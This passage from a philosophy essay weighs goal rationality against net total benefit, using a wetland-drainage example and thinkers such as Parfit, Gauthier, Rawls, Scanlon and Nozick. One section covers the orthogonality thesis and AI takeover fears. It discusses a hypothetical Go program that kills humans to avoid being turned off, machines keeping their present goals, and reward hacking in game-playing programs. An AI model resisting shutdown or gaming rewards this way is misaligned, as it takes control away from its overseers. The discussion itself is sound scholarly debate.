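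Suppose a farmer further upstream dug ditches that flooded the landowner's house. The landowner would probably resent it and think the farmer had a reason to stop. If so, the landowner has the same kind of reason to spare the village. He could consistently avoid this conclusion by saying that he would merely dislike the flood and try to prevent it, but few people think of injuries to themselves this way.

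Nagel later narrowed his claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He still held that pain gives anyone a reason to relieve it, but he thought a man's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gives a reason mainly to the man himself. On this view, the landowner has a reason to prevent injuries and misery in the village, but perhaps little reason to help a villager who wants to photograph every kind of reed.

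In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit attacked Hume's view with an example. A man cares about his future pain like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs and his preferences can be consistent, but he seems irrational. If he is, we can sometimes criticise ends themselves.

A goal with a negative total isn't necessarily irrational. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that when one act would be best for us and another would be best impartially, we often have sufficient reason to do either. For example, someone might rationally save either his own life or the lives of several strangers. A landowner could plausibly be rational to take a gain of 50 that causes others a loss of 72, but this is much less plausible if he would gain only 1. Parfit also thought that whether people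 are rational depends on their beliefs. A landowner who has no idea that the marsh holds back water isn't irrational to drain it, although there is a strong reason not to.

### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier accepted that rational people pursue their own interests and argued that this gives them a reason to restrain themselves. Suppose two farmers live on opposite banks of a river. Each would gain 50 by draining his land, but the water would do 70 of damage to the other. If both follow their own interests, like the herders on the shared pasture, they drain their land and end up worse off, at −20 each. If they agree to leave their land alone and keep the agreement, both stay at 0.

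Gauthier recommended being the kind of person who keeps such agreements with others who will keep them too. Whether this pays depends on how well people can judge each other. If a farmer plans to cheat and his neighbour doesn't notice, he gains 50. If the neighbour notices, she drains her land as well, and he ends up at −20. Let s be the chance that she notices. A cheat then expects

50 × (1 − s) − 20 × s = 50 − 70s

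which is less than 0 if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If his neighbour would always recognise an honest man, he does better to be one whenever s is above that level.

Critics object that being trustworthy may benefit someone even if it isn't rational for them to keep their word when the time comes. Once the neighbour has left her land alone, the farmer would still gain 50 by draining his own. Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Parfit disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. For example, a man facing a robber might take a drug that stops him from acting sensibly, so that threats no longer work on him.

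Gauthier's argument gives the wetland owner a reason to keep a bargain with the households. If they pay him 60 to leave the wetland alone, he could drain it anyway and have 110. But if they can tell that he would do this, they won't pay, and he will get only 50.

The argument doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer him. Gauthier thought that when people fish in the same river, someone who dumps waste upstream isn't taking advantage of those downstream if they have no dealings with him, because he would do the same if nobody lived there. Once they trade or cooperate with him, he has to bear the cost. The birds can never trade or cooperate with him, and neither can villagers who haven't been born yet.

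### Would a more intelligent agent change its goal?

Sidgwick's egoist understands the argument for the general good but isn't moved by it. Philosophers have debated whether a highly intelligent machine could be like this. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. People who fear that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity often combine this thesis with the claim that humans couldn't control a superintelligent machine.

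Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. But a machine that can escape human control needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and look at the wider situation. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it.

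Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. According to the standard picture, it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly couldn't work out that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal", or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

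Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility and conclude that it is false. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing all humans would have zero utility if it left the number of wins unchanged.

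We could instead define negative utility without mentioning the agent's goal, for instance as a fall in the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. Häggström accepts that the program could then recognise the claim as true, but it might not act on it. It would be certain to do so only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them.

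Net total benefit is also defined independently of the agent's goal. Once we have settled the weights and the common scale, the landowner or a machine can calculate the −22 correctly, whatever their goals. The dispute is over whether knowing the figure would give them a reason to stop, or motivate them to do so.

Müller and Cannon point out that humans reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström answers that a machine would use its present goal to judge a new one. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would produce, and would normally keep the one it has. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy its paperclips if it refused and promised it a huge number of them if it agreed.

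If a machine gave up paperclips simply because it found a worthier aim, Häggström would say paperclips were never its only final goal. This reply is a little too convenient, because we could redescribe any change of goal the same way. He admits his reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't guarantee that a machine would act morally. Internalists usually say that a person who talks well about ethics but is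 never moved by it isn't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong but kept killing.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values from the text they learn from. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model what a superintelligent computer would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model gave moral reasons against causing unnecessary harm. Such an answer is evidence that the model understands morality, but Dung's point is that it could still lack the motivation to act morally. He also notes that developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by going round in circles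 instead of playing the game.

### Goals that help to bring themselves about

Some philosophers call a goal rational in a quite different sense. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, ask what makes a goal likely to succeed once somebody has set it. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, expresses their basic idea as a comparison of probabilities:

P(the agent reaches G, given that she sets G as a goal) > P(the agent reaches G)

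Edvardsson and Hansson list four properties a goal should have. It should be precise, so that the agent knows what to aim for and by when. It should be evaluable, so that she can tell how far she has got. It should be approachable, meaning that she can at least get closer to it, and it should be motivating.

These properties can conflict. In one of their examples, a team could aim to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals, with further targets for the rest, or to beat all its opponents easily. The first goal is more precise, but the second may inspire the players more and so lead to better results.

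The goal "Lower the water in the bottom field by half a metre before October" could meet all four criteria. The landowner can measure the water level, and the thought of the wheat may keep him digging, but the total is still −22. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, suggests that readers who find this use of "rational" too broad can say "functional" or "successful" instead. Neither word implies that the goal is worth pursuing.

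Olsson objects that if these were the only criteria, the most rational goals would be trivial ones such as raising one's hand. Getting a good education would look irrational by comparison because it is harder. He would use the criteria to break ties between otherwise equally attractive goals. Edvardsson Björnberg raises a related problem about goals the agent would have reached anyway. If the marsh were about to dry out by itself, setting the goal of drying it would achieve nothing.

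She also thinks a person's goals should fit together reasonably well. If the landowner wants both a dry field and a safe village, his goals conflict, and he has a reason to reconsider them. But he could remove the conflict by giving up either goal, and this standard doesn't require him to give up the wheat.

### When to give up a goal

The landowner may discover only after he starts digging that the marsh holds back floodwater. *Setting and Revising Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2016) argues that new doubts about whether a goal is achievable or desirable give an agent a first reason to reconsider it. Whether she should change it also depends on pragmatic, moral and symbolic factors. Goals need some stability, since an agent who reconsidered hers every day would finish very little. *Cautious utopias* (2015) recommends keeping very long-term environmental goals open to adjustment as desires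 or circumstances change.

How much work remains can affect the total. Suppose the ditches don't increase the flood risk until they are finished, and the landowner can't recover what he has already spent. If he has spent 20 of the 30, finishing would bring him 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the total from that point is 70 + 8 − 80 = −2, so he should still stop if he wants the highest total. If he has spent 25, the total from finishing is 75 + 8 − 80 = +3. Starting the project was a mistake, but by then it is better to finish it. A developer could therefore make a bad project worth finishing by rushing the early work, so it is a good idea to assess the side effects before digging starts.

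### Gains for some people and losses for others

In the version with fourteen households, the total is +2, but each household loses 4 and gets nothing in return. Someone who takes a bitter medicine also accepts a loss for a larger gain, but she gets the gain herself. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society and so doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. He used that distinction to explain why a gain to one person doesn't simply cancel a loss to another. Sidgwick had already used it to explain why an egoist may care specially about himself.

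Defenders of the sum can point out that almost every useful project leaves somebody slightly worse off. If no gain to one person could justify a loss to another, a single household could block a hospital because of the noise. They can also note that Harsanyi derived a weighted sum without assuming that society is one person. Critics may answer that he came close to assuming this by requiring the social ranking to obey the same axioms as a single person's preferences.

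T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has an example that supports a narrower objection. A man trapped in a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Suppose his pain is a loss of 1,000 and each of a million viewers would lose 0.01. The viewers would lose 10,000 in total, but most people would still rescue him. Scanlon suggests comparing people's complaints one at a time, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the trapped man's.

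However, this method doesn't help the village. The landowner would lose 50 if he couldn't drain the wetland, while each household would lose 4 if he did. Comparing his loss with each household's separately favours the landowner even with twenty households, when the total is −22. Anyone who wants to protect the village because many people would suffer has to add up their losses in some way.

### Rights

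The villagers could claim a right not to be flooded. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what people may do to reach their goals, rather than as losses to weigh against gains. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a surgeon shows the appeal of this view. The surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and giving them the visitor's organs. This would save four more lives than it took, but hardly anyone thinks he should do it.

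One reply is to count more of the consequences. If surgeons killed visitors, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and many would die for lack of treatment. That may explain why surgeons shouldn't have a policy of killing visitors. But the reply seems to miss the main point, because killing the visitor would be wrong even if nobody ever found out.

Few people believe rights can never give way. If draining the wetland were the only way to prevent a famine, most would allow it and compensate the households. Anyone who thinks a right gives way to a large enough gain has to estimate the size of the gain. A right can therefore raise the total a project needs without making the total irrelevant.

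Rights are also hard to apply to risks. The ditches raise each household's chance of a flood by 0.1, which is serious, but a right against every added risk would also forbid driving through the village. Nozick considered allowing some risky activities if those who benefit compensate the people they endanger.

### If the winners could pay the losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test meant to avoid comparing different people's utilities. Under Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In money terms, the landowner and the grain buyer gain 58 and the fourteen households lose 56. The winners could pay the 56 and keep 2, so the project passes.

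A goal can pass the compensation test whether or not the people who gain from it actually compensate the households. If they do, nobody loses and there is little to object to. Otherwise, the fact that they could have paid doesn't make the households any better off. Sen made this objection, and it is hard to answer in a single case.

Hicks thought that over many projects the gains and losses would tend to even out. Suppose each of 100 projects gives 7 to a randomly chosen half of the population and takes 5 from the other half. The average person gains 1 per project, or 100 in all. Only about 4% of people, those who won fewer than 42 times, would end up worse off. This is a good reason to accept some uncompensated losses if they fall at random, whereas families who live downstream will lose from one drainage project after another.

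The test's result can also depend on the starting situation. The duck hunters in the earlier survey would pay $247 each to keep their marshes but wanted $1,044 each to give them up. Suppose drained land is worth $500 per hunter to a farmer. If the marsh is still there, draining it fails the test because the farmer would gain less than the hunters would need in compensation. If it has already been drained, restoring it also fails, because the hunters would pay less than the farmer would lose. Tibor Scitovsky found the opposite problem in 1941, that a change and its reversal can both pass the test.

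### Values that may have no common scale

Some people think that no exchange rate exists between wheat and the last bitterns in the valley. Joseph Raz gave a general argument for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose someone thinks a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse for her than one as a clarinettist. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better. She may find that it doesn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equal. Her preferences then violate the completeness axiom, and no single utility function can represent them. If the wheat gained by drainage and the bitterns lost are incomparable in the same way, the total isn't positive, negative or zero.

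Perhaps one career really is better and she just can't tell. But even if Raz is right, some comparisons remain easy. Ruth Chang points out that it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. We can likewise compare a nation's last bitterns with one extra parking space. Incommensurable values are therefore a reason to expect that some totals have no definite sign, but not a reason to give up totals altogether.

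Heylighen makes the more practical objection that no algorithm can precisely calculate the value of each option in ordinary life. When people choose between products, they consider safety, sustainability, price, beauty and much else. Even someone who listed 24 criteria couldn't say exactly how an option scores on each, or whether sustainability is one and a half times or three times as important as safety. Heylighen adds that even in narrow technical decisions, where the numbers are available, formal methods rarely do better than an experienced expert.

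### A standard and a way of deciding

If the expert does as well without calculating, she may be right not to calculate. A standard determines which choice is better, while a decision procedure is how someone chooses. Sidgwick saw that the two can differ, since universal happiness might be the ultimate standard even if people did more good by aiming at something else.

Suppose a council decides on many small drainage projects, and each wrong decision loses 20. A full assessment costs 4 and leads to the right decision 95% of the time. A simple rule against draining land above a village costs nothing to apply and is right 85% of the time. The expected loss per project is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 with an assessment and 0.15 × 20 = 3 with the rule. To maximize the total, the council should therefore use the rule instead of calculating the total for each project. If a wrong decision lost more than 40,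 assessments would have the lower expected loss.

Bias is another reason for caution. A somewhat lower estimate of the flood risk would make the wetland total positive. The landowner gains 50 if he believes the lower estimate, so he is a poor judge of it. He might do better to follow a rule against draining without his neighbours' consent, or to let an independent engineer estimate the risk.

Peter Railton applied the distinction to personal life in a 1984 article. In his example, a man travels to see his wife because he loves her, without working out whether the fare would do more good as a donation. Railton thought the man could still accept the total as his standard, provided he would change how he lives if he came to believe that living that way did more harm than good.

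An appeal to total benefit can also defend rights. A surgeon who never considers killing a visitor for his organs will probably save more lives over a career than one who keeps looking for exceptions. But someone who believes in rights will say that this misidentifies why the killing is wrong. The visitor's complaint is that the surgeon killed him, and it would be just as strong if killing him had saved more lives.
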